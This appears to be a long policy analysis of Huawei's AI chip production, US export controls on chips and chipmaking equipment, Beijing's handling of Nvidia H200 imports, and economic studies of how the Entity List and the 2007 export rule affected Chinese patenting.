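Huawei already makes up for some of its chips' weakness by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. On paper it has about 290 H100e, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 B300s, Nvidia's nearest equivalent. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that Western analysts misjudge China because they compare single chips instead of whole systems.

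Liao has a point about performance. A laboratory cares how fast its model trains, and 384 mediocre chips with good connections can beat 72 excellent ones. Large systems also suit models that use only a few of their many specialised parts, or "experts", for each word, because spreading the experts across more chips leaves fewer on each. But linking chips doesn't increase the supply, and a CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many as Nvidia's rack. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 such systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

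The benefits also shrink as the systems grow. In a CloudMatrix, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, with 8,192 chips, cannot do this, so its speed will depend on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published measurements of how well it works. Huawei planned a still larger system, for the Ascend 960, with 15,488 chips. SETN reports that Huawei has cut this to 4,096, which an expert attributed to shortages of production capacity and HBM. However, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still gives the larger number.

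### The Horinger data centre

One of China's largest AI data centres is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and Huawei owns the chips in it. Chinese companies rarely publish how many chips they use, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the number at Horinger from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred fans and a plume of vapour showed which buildings were running. They concluded that three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

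That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger is roughly two years behind the record, since the largest site in August 2024, owned by Google, had about 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. It will probably fall further behind, because the world record has been doubling every seven months, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters in 18 months, to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Other Chinese sites are growing faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one in nearby Ulanqab, which ByteDance may be using, already has about 123,000 H100e and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

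China can afford to power inefficient chips if it can get enough of them. Horinger's computers have about 2.1 kilowatts of power for each H100e, while a data centre full of H100s needs about 1.4, even with cooling included, and one full of B200s needs less than 0.9. But electricity in Inner Mongolia costs as little as 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), so an H100e at Horinger uses less than $1,000 of it a year. That is little compared with the capital cost of the site, which Epoch AI puts at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e.

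Horinger is weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing than its size suggests, because almost all its chips are 910Cs, many of which contain TSMC processors and Korean memory. Cottier and Bye expect the next building, due to open in December, to hold 910Cs too. The first building meant for the Ascend 950 is still under construction and should open in early 2028. DeepSeek may provide a better test sooner. It reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs elsewhere in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). These would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now, but would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

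### How much would be enough

Huawei could meet China's demand with far less output than Nvidia's, because Nvidia supplies most of the world. Chinese companies used to account for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. If they wanted the same share of its output in 2026, they would need about 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e, and Huawei would meet 15–19% of that. If they wanted only 5%, which is close to China's share of the computing power that companies owned at the end of 2025, they would need about 1.2 million H100e, and Huawei would meet three-quarters of that.

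By the easier standard, China is fairly close to self-sufficiency today but may not remain so. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, and 5% of that would be about five times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will add to China's total. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, has reported that its newest chip beats the H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But these companies compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes they will take 35% of CXMT's HBM by 2028, which would make total Chinese output about 50% larger than Huawei's.

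Huawei does better as a supplier of chips for running models. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Later output depends on the memory makers. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts production on 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s. That would probably be enough for China's current level of AI spending, but far too little to match the United States. Epoch AI describes this calculation as much rougher than its others.

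Chinese memory companies are expanding. CXMT announced a new generation of ordinary memory in September, and Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027. The design has twice as many data connections as the current standard, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). A conference paper can show that engineers have made a design work, but producing millions of units is much harder.

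### Controls on chips and controls on the means to make them

Different export controls have opposite effects on China's self-reliance in chips. A ban on finished chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei and so raises demand for Chinese chips, while limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment reduce the supply. The extra demand leads to more chips only if factories have the machines and memory to make them.

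A made-up example shows how the two kinds of control combine. Suppose Chinese companies want five million H100e a year and prefer American chips. They can get up to four million H100e of American chips if the US government allows it. Chinese factories can make one million under strict limits on equipment and HBM, or three million under permissive ones.

| Rules on finished chips | Rules on equipment and HBM | Chinese chips (million H100e) | American chips | Total |
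|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict | Permissive | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Permissive | Strict | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Strict controls on both leave China with the least computing power. Huawei has plenty of customers but cannot supply most of them, which looks much like the real situation in late 2026.

Export controls do most to make China self-reliant when they block sales of chips but allow sales of what China needs to make them. The situation before December 2024 was close to this, when Nvidia could not sell China its best chips but Samsung could still sell it high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies used that time to buy 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei gained customers from Nvidia's lost sales and the memory it needed to supply them.

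Selling China chips while withholding chipmaking equipment is the popular compromise, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 moved in that direction. This policy gives China plenty of computing power but makes it depend on America for most of that power. If the sales stopped, the total in the example would fall from five million to one million. The argument that American chips hold Huawei back fails when equipment limits work, because Huawei still sells everything it makes.

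If Washington is permissive about both AI chips and the machines that make them, Chinese factories make no more chips than before, since most customers buy American. But the factories could buy the machines to expand if they lost access to American chips, so China's dependence on those chips would be easier to reverse. Only when China can buy the machines does a ban on finished chips clearly increase Chinese production, from one million chips to three million. Allowing a small quota of American chips would make little difference to that increase, because a China limited to 900,000 of them would still want all three million that its own factories could make.

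The example ignores changes over time, and including them would somewhat strengthen the self-reliance argument. High prices for Ascend chips bring in money that Huawei and its suppliers can invest. Equipment controls also create demand for Chinese machines, an effect Paul Triolo calls rocket fuel. Limiting supply today could therefore raise it in the 2030s. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030 if it masters advanced lithography while American data centres run short of electricity.

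The example also leaves out Beijing's decisions. Beijing kept most licensed H200s out in 2026, which protected Huawei about as much as an American ban would have. In September Huawei was already raising prices and turning down foreign business, so a stricter American ban on chips would have given it more customers it could not serve. For the next few years, Chinese output probably depends much more on access to memory and chipmaking machines than on American chip bans.

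Those limits don't cover most of the tools for bonding one layer of processor to another, according to Epoch AI, and these may be the ones Huawei needs most. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Two-layer chips look possible with equipment that China can buy today, but the controls cover some of the tools for improving yields and adding a third layer, which Huawei would need to reach its target for 2031.

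## Whether Beijing would let its companies depend on American chips

Huawei will probably be unable to meet Chinese demand for years, so Chinese companies have good reason to buy American chips when they can. But Nvidia's case for selling to them also depends on the Chinese government allowing the purchases for long enough that switching away from Nvidia would become difficult. Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 to China in the summer of 2025 and of the much stronger H200 that December, but both times Beijing held its companies back from buying them.

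### Self-reliance before the AI chip controls

Judging by the dates, David Feith is largely right that China wanted its own chips before the United States restricted any for AI. In 2014 the Chinese government published a national semiconductor plan and set up a state chip fund with 138.7 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. A second phase of the chip fund added about 204 billion yuan in 2019. The first two phases came to 343 billion yuan, almost the same as the 344 billion of the third phase, which followed the AI chip controls.

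American pressure may have prompted some of the earlier spending. In April 2018, as Zongyuan Zoe Liu recounts for CFR, the United States crippled ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, by cutting it off from nearly all American components. A year later, Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The 2014 fund came before both actions, but the 2019 phase came after them.

After 2022, Beijing also changed how it treated the companies that buy chips. It had subsidised chip factories but left AI companies free to choose their suppliers. They chose Nvidia, which had 95% of the market by Jensen Huang's account. Eight years of state support had not produced a Chinese chip that these companies preferred. Beijing then ordered data centre operators to buy mostly Chinese chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a push for Chinese suppliers to cover up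 to 80% of demand.

### From the H20 to the H200

Washington halted H20 sales without warning in April 2025, exposing Chinese companies that had built their systems around the chip, according to ETO. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* recounts that Washington reversed the halt in July, four days after Huang met President Trump.

By then, Beijing had become suspicious. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that month to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that could let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. In September, Beijing barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) by ITIF, an American think tank. ITIF concluded that the earlier American ban had done exactly what China wanted.

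Beijing responded more warmly to the H200. The planning agency and the industry ministry asked Alibaba and other companies how many they needed. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* reports that officials saw any purchases as a temporary remedy for the shortage of training chips, and considered tying each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought. They planned to tell companies their decision through "window guidance", informal instructions that the government does not publish, so most of what outsiders know about the policy comes from unnamed people. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, predicted that Beijing would not let the chips in on a large scale.

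In January 2026 Beijing approved about 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. None arrived for months, and Beijing was only partly to blame. The State Department pressed for tighter terms and a security review, which delayed the American licences. The two governments' rules also conflicted, because American regulators required buyers to use the chips inside China while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

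Beijing relented slightly in July, when officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the planning agency had to approve every purchase, and that regulators wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

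By November several large companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The table compares these numbers with the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, counting each H200 as one H100e.

| H200s in 2026 | Number | Share of Huawei's yearly output |
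|---|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington by May (including AMD equivalents) | 880,000 | 100% |
| Approved by Beijing in January | 400,000 | 45% |
| Upper limit on approvals reported in July | 200,000 | 23% |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 | 68% |
| In mainland China by November (Grunewald's estimate) | 40,000 | 5% |

The chips in Hong Kong equal about eight months of Huawei's production. They would add a third to the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Nvidia probably hadn't been paid for most of them, since its $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October would cover only about 90,000 chips. AsiaOne reports that when Nvidia halted shipments in November, it also left any further sales out of its forecast.

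### Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the market

In the spring of 2026 Huang still put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that its share was 66% in 2024 and expected it to settle at around 8% in the coming years. If the 66% is comparable with Huang's earlier figure of 95%, Nvidia lost a substantial part of the market while it could still sell the H20.

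Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure averages $3 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion in the quarter to October was 80% of that. Huang's figure of "zero" was about right in the spring but wrong by the autumn, even without counting smuggled or rented chips.

Huawei's customers have also changed. In December 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a semiconductor consultant told the Chinese magazine Caixin that Huawei relied heavily on a state programme to replace foreign technology, and that no cloud company treated Chinese chips as its main choice. Within months, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed large orders. Much of the demand followed the April release of DeepSeek's V4 model, which DeepSeek had tuned for Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers. Huang had warned about this kind of loop between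 software and chip sales.

### Faster AI or independence

The Chinese debate over the H200 was mostly about the immediate need for chips and the longer-term risk of dependence. Supporters of buying it cited a shortage of chips for training large models. One cloud company's representative told Caixin that Chinese chips only matched the H20, and that the H200 was "undoubtedly the best option" commercially. The consultant estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million AI chips, far more than Chinese designers could supply, so imports would hardly hurt those designers at first. He expected the harm to come later, as developers grew more reliant on Nvidia's software.

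Xiang Ligang, a well-known telecoms commentator, thought China should buy very few American chips. He argued that Washington could approve sales one day and ban them the next, and that American politicians had suggested Nvidia's chips could contain backdoors. He also said there was no shortage, since some Chinese data centres were underused. Prices in late 2026 cast doubt on this last claim. A server with eight H200s then cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, compared with about $27,000 for a licensed one, although the server price includes other parts.

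Official newspapers worried more about dependence. *Economic Daily* argued that temporarily loosening controls could not repair the distrust American policy had created, while *People's Daily* warned that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, called the H200 offer a "strategy in plain sight" to keep China reliant on American chips. According to ThePrint, he also thought Washington was withholding its best chips while selling weaker ones to blunt China's drive for full self-sufficiency.

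Huang would agree with much of this, which is a problem for his argument because the more convincingly he explains how dependence works, the more reason Chinese officials have to prevent it. One cloud company representative thought both sides exaggerated. He told Caixin that China once imported all its computers and eventually made everything at home.

Beijing compromised by letting in some American chips for the companies building the largest models and steering smaller companies to Chinese suppliers. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, called the January approvals a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions. She seems right about what the companies needed, but too hopeful about how many chips they would get.

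### Why Beijing held back

In October 2025, Chris McGuire said that China was probably refusing the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC Official Chris McGuire on the US-China Tech Freeze* (2025). He reasoned that China could make so few chips that a genuine refusal would cripple its own AI industry. The H200 offer in December seemed to reward such a tactic. Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) called the offer a diplomatic victory for China and part of an exchange of "rare earths for chips" (China dominates the supply of these minerals). Michael Horowitz, a colleague of McGuire's at CFR, warned that Beijing might reject the H200 too and demand Blackwells.

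A year later, Washington still hadn't offered Blackwell data-centre chips, and Beijing was showing interest in a weaker product, the RTX PRO 5500, a Blackwell card for professional desktop computers that complies with the American limits. In September China's industry ministry asked companies how many they wanted and signalled that it would approve the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). A government holding out for the best American chips would have less reason to welcome this card. McGuire's theory explains the companies' behaviour somewhat better than the government's. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies passed over a similar card in 2025 because they hoped for better chips, and ordered the new one once that hope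 faded.

The theory that Beijing made a lasting choice of self-reliance fits more of the evidence, including the import limits and the pressure to buy Chinese chips. But it does not explain the RTX PRO 5500, which companies plan to use mainly for running models, a task for which officials wanted them to use Chinese processors. Beijing also did not stop its companies from renting American chips abroad. An engineer in Beijing who trains a model on American chips rented in Malaysia still writes code for CUDA. Officials seem to have cared more about preserving domestic demand for Chinese chips than about ending developers' reliance on American software.

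Others, including a Hudson Institute commentary, attribute Beijing's reluctance to fear of another cut-off after Chinese companies' experience of repeated American controls. The H20 gave those companies good reason to worry. But buyers who expect a cut-off usually stock up, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in late 2024. H200s have no kill switch, so 600,000 of them in mainland data centres would keep working after a new ban. Fear of a cut-off is a much better explanation for why China wants its own factories than for why the chips were left in Hong Kong. Officials who believed the chips had backdoors would have a stronger reason to refuse them, but then they should have refused all of them.

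The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants self-reliance because it expects American supplies to stop at some point. It therefore wants Chinese chip companies to have customers, and engineers to improve their software, but it lets in American chips when the shortage becomes too damaging. Huawei already sells everything it makes, so the H200 threatened its sales less than its software, which Chinese programmers would have less reason to work on.

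### What the episode does to each side's claims

American permission may not be enough for Nvidia to keep the Chinese market. Washington licensed ten buyers for the H200, but Beijing did most of the blocking from the summer onwards. This also weakens Huang's repeated claim that American policy is to blame for Nvidia's lost share. ITIF is right that an American ban helps Beijing protect its chipmakers, but Beijing has shown that it can also protect them without one.

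Among supporters of strict controls, CNAS (2025) dismissed the idea that China would stay "hooked" on American AI technology, citing Beijing's drive for self-reliance. This may prove right about the government, but four years after the first controls, Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's products. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that their orders for the RTX PRO 5500 had passed six million cards by October, at about $11,400 each. 정's *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (2026) reports more than ten million by December. These figures probably exaggerate demand, because Nvidia had warned partners that they might get only 5–10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Still, even a tenth of the December total would be a million cards.

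Chinese companies' reaction to the November rule on remote access also casts doubt on the claim that China will replace American chips at the same pace whatever Washington does. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. About two weeks after the rule came out, it was considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. None of the three had settled on amounts, and Chinese factories may be unable to fill the orders. Still, all three had planned to keep spending heavily on American technology before the rule led them to reconsider.

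### What steady access might have done

Between October 2022 and December 2025, Washington changed what Nvidia could sell to China at least five times. After so many changes, even a Chinese company with no interest in self-reliance would want a second supplier. Beijing might limit imports of American chips because it no longer trusts the supply, or because it would want companies to use Chinese chips even if the supply were reliable. The H200 episode alone is not enough to tell these motives apart.

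The years before 2022 are better evidence of the effects of steady access. Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and relied on them almost completely, even as the state spent heavily on its own chip industry. But Chinese AI chips were much worse then, and far fewer companies were training large models. Beijing also had less reason to think that Washington would cut off the supply.

To repeat that experiment, the United States would have to sell good chips for several years under terms that Chinese buyers expected to last. They had little reason to expect the January 2026 policy to last, because BIS can rewrite it at any time and members of both parties in Congress had tried to stop or limit the sales before they began.

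## Whether restrictions make Chinese companies innovate more

A Chinese company that can no longer buy an American product may spend more on research to replace it. But it may also lose the parts, partners and revenue that its research depended on. Paul Triolo's claim that the controls were "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers relies heavily on unnamed industry sources. Economists have looked for similar effects in company records, mostly after restrictions that predate the AI chip controls. In one study, the affected companies' patents rose by about 41%, while in another they fell by about 10%.

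### How to measure the effect

Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). Almost any Chinese company will therefore have more patents after a restriction than before it, whatever effect the restriction had.

Most of the studies deal with this through difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected companies with the change in similar companies that the restriction missed. Suppose the average company in each group files these numbers of patents a year:

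| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected companies | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Unaffected companies | 8 | 12 | +4 |

The method attributes 8 − 4 = 4 patents to the restriction. That is 40% of the affected companies' original 10 patents, but 29% of the 14 they would have filed without the restriction, so the percentage depends on which base a study uses. The estimate can be negative even when patents rise. If the affected companies had gone from 10 patents to 13, it would be −1.

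Comparing companies affected by a restriction with unaffected ones gives the right answer only if patenting in both groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Researchers usually check that the groups grew in parallel before the restriction, but something else may still have happened to one of them at the same time. The comparison also cannot show whether China as a whole became more inventive. Suppose an affected company hires an engineer who would have produced one patent a year for an unaffected company, and the engineer produces the same patent for the new employer. The affected company gains one patent a year and the unaffected company loses one, so the difference between them changes by two while China's total stays the same.

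### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The best evidence that restrictions spur research comes from a rule that BIS issued in June 2007. It required exporters to get a licence to ship certain American goods to China if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Many exporters could not tell which customers had military ties, and avoided any sale that might break the rule.

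BIS's draft covered 77 customs categories of goods. After a review, BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included many kinds of electrical equipment. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The data cover about 10,000 companies between 2000 and 2013.

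The affected companies' purchases of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value relative to the comparison group. Their purchases of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers made up for only part of the loss. The affected companies' R&D spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3%, and their number of active inventors (people who appear on at least one application that year) by 30.4%. Private companies accounted for most of the response.

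These percentages are less exact than they look. Patents rose by 65.1% in fields related to the controlled goods and by 41.6% in all other fields, yet the total rose by only 41.3%, which would be impossible in a simple count. It is possible here because each figure was estimated separately, on a mathematical scale that allows for companies with no patents. A simpler measure, the share of companies that filed any patent, rose by 2.8 percentage points.

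The evidence that R&D spending rose is also weaker than the evidence that patents did. In a comparison that paired each affected company with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose clearly, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods was the most consistent result across the study's checks. China also reformed its patent system in 2006, a year before the rule. The reform applied to everyone, but it would distort the comparison if it encouraged makers of electrical goods, say, more than makers of optical instruments.

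The largest effect was on Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods to the affected importers. Their related patents started very low, at about one a year for every 50 suppliers, and rose by 361% to about one for every 11.

The suppliers were also identified from tax invoices from 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that began selling these goods only because its research had succeeded would therefore count as a supplier, which may exaggerate the effect.

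Although the importers did more research, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

### Patents after the Entity List

The Entity List restricts named companies rather than goods, and BIS usually starts from a presumption of denial.

Cao and colleagues found 182 of the list's Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database. Their main estimates compare companies that BIS added between 2013 and 2019 with companies in the same sector that had a similar record of patenting. The targeted companies filed an estimated 9.9% fewer patents than they would have if they had not been listed. When the researchers weighted patents by how often later ones cite them, a common measure of quality, the estimated loss was 14.0%.

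The loss came from companies that had worked with American inventors and did so less after BIS listed them. Companies without such partners filed somewhat more patents than before. The 2024 paper attributes the loss "entirely" to the first group, while a revised version, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), reports the same headline figures but attributes the loss "primarily" to them. Companies with the largest patent holdings in their industry lost less, which suggests that a company like Huawei can withstand being listed better than most.

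Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite. They studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reported that the Entity List raised targeted companies' patent applications by about 66%. But they measured patents in logarithms, so their coefficient of 0.664 corresponds to an increase of about 94% (e^0.664 − 1). The gains were mainly in companies facing stronger competition and higher costs.

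There are reasons to doubt an effect that large. The sample has only 30 targeted companies, and before BIS listed them they typically filed about 23 patents a year, compared with 6 for the other companies. Their applications also jumped in the year they were listed. Research rarely leads to a patent application that fast, so some companies may have filed for inventions they already had. BIS may also have picked companies whose research was about to yield more patents anyway. The study treats the listing as a random shock because companies could hardly predict it, but that does not rule out such selection. The two groups' patenting did not clearly diverge in the years before the listing, which is some evidence against selection, but this check is weak with 30 companies.

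*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a very preliminary draft, also finds gains among targeted listed companies. These companies spent about 195 to 248 million yuan more a year on R&D, compared with an average of 684 million. Their patents rose too. The main patent estimates adjust for industry and year but not for each company's usual level of patenting. Targeted companies filed twice as many patents as others on average, so part of the apparent gain may be a difference that existed before they were targeted. However, the year-by-year estimates also point to a gain.

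The draft's most interesting result is that patenting rose among companies that BIS did not target. Publicly traded companies that imported the same American goods as the targeted ones did more R&D and filed more patents, perhaps because they feared being cut off too. Companies in the same industries as the targeted companies' Chinese suppliers filed 17% or 53% more patents, depending on the statistical model.

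The results for the suppliers are contradictory. The paper's abstract reports that they filed more patents, but the body reports that they filed fewer and that their R&D spending did not clearly change. Their share prices rose by about 3.5% in the days around the listings, so investors evidently expected them to win business. The paper suggests that suppliers invented less because they no longer faced the best foreign competitors, in which case protection from imports can make a company richer without making it more inventive.

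### Smaller companies that survive

Patents are a weak indicator of how well a company is doing. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied the finances from 2012 to 2024 of 149 public and private companies on the Entity List. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that being listed reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. It had no clear effect on profits or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts.

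Revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies BIS had listed before 2020. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing.

Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list had enough data to be included, which meant at least three years of records after listing. Companies that collapsed quickly are therefore missing, and the study cannot show how many survived. The results may also err in the other direction, because a company that moves its business to a new, unlisted affiliate will seem to have shrunk, and the study could not track such moves.

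The fall in revenue also casts doubt on one of Zhang and colleagues' results, because they measured R&D as a share of operating income. If a company with revenue of 100 million yuan spends 5 million on research, the share is 5%. If revenue then falls by 58% and research spending stays the same, the share rises to 12%. Liu, Ruan and Zheng measured R&D in yuan and still found an increase, so the effect may be real.

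A company can shrink and still file more patents. Albertson and colleagues found that companies' intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell sharply, then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. They suspect new patents explain the recovery, but company accounts do not separate patents from other intangible assets.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Restriction | Affected companies | Years | Estimated effect |
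|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Goods, 2007 | Importers | 2000–2013 | Patents +41% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Goods, 2007 | Chinese suppliers | 2000–2013 | Related patents +361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Targeted companies | 2006–2021 | Patents −10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | 30 publicly traded companies | 2017–2022 | Patents +94% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 public and private companies | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58% |

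The type of restriction probably explains a good deal of the difference. An importer that lost one kind of component in 2007 could still buy other American products and work with American inventors. A company on the Entity List loses access to most American technology, and its partners may avoid even work that remains legal. The 2007 rule also cut off every Chinese buyer of a product with suspected military uses, so Chinese suppliers could sell substitutes to the whole market, whereas only one company needs substitutes when BIS lists a single company.

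But this cannot explain why studies of the Entity List disagree with one another. Albertson and colleagues mention four more papers that find increased innovation after listings, which makes Cao and colleagues look like the exception. However, the number of papers can mislead, because studies of publicly traded companies largely share the same few dozen cases. By the end of 2023, BIS had added only 46 companies to the list while their shares traded on mainland exchanges, according to Liu, Ruan and Zheng. Cao and colleagues included many other companies and chose comparison companies with similar patent records, which makes their estimate more convincing than that of Zhang and colleagues.

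The results also depend on which patents are counted. Liu, Liu and colleagues counted applications in China, including utility models, which protect smaller improvements. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, and judged quality by applications to the American, European and international patent offices. Few Chinese inventions reach those offices. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only 1% of Chinese patents are also filed in the United States. A company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to pay for foreign patents, even if its engineers are just as productive. The 14.0% loss of quality may therefore partly reflect lost markets. The 9.9% fall is harder to explain this way because it includes patents filed only in China.

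Suppliers and targeted companies can also respond in opposite ways. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which fields of technology draw on which others. Patenting rose modestly in fields that the targeted companies' fields drew on, and fell in fields that drew on the targeted companies' fields. This finding and the suppliers' response in 2007 give some support to Triolo's account of Chinese toolmakers, though the poor results for direct suppliers in Liu, Ruan and Zheng's draft count against it.

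A company has little reason to invent a substitute if it can buy one elsewhere. When BIS chose which goods to control in 2007, it considered whether other countries sold them, so the final list probably favoured goods that were hard to replace. Chipmaking equipment has been easier to replace, at least in part. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study of monthly trade from 2017 to August 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that American controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21% but raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment there by 66%. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

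These customs categories are broad, and much of the equipment may have been for making older kinds of chips. Some buyers were probably stocking up before the rules tightened further. Even so, Chinese factories responded to American controls partly by buying more foreign machines, which left less of the market to Chinese toolmakers than Triolo's account suggests.

### How far the findings apply to AI chips

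The AI chip controls resemble both kinds of restriction. Like the 2007 rule, they deny a product to buyers throughout China, so Alibaba and ByteDance are in a similar position to the importers of 2007. Huawei is on the Entity List, but it is also the main supplier of substitutes for the restricted chips. The studies suggest that being listed should shrink Huawei and that its rivals' absence should help it. Its rising chip revenue suggests that the second effect is now stronger in its chip business.

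Almost none of the evidence covers the period since October 2022. The study of the 2007 rule ends in 2013, and Cao and colleagues' patent data end in 2021. Albertson and colleagues' data run to 2024, but they required three years of records after each listing, so BIS must have listed their companies by 2022.

Even with newer data, researchers would still struggle to find a comparison group, because the October 2022 rule affected every Chinese company that wanted the best AI chips. At the same time, the state was spending heavily on the chip industry and demand for AI was growing everywhere. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent push for self-sufficiency. It cites growing factory capacity, wider use of Chinese AI processors and a larger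 market share for Chinese toolmakers. These trends fit its argument, but some of this growth would have happened without the controls.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examines the AI chip rules more directly. It compares how often programmers copied projects related to large language models and all other projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy changes, including the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. But ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first chip rule and would have drawn programmers to language models even without the rule.

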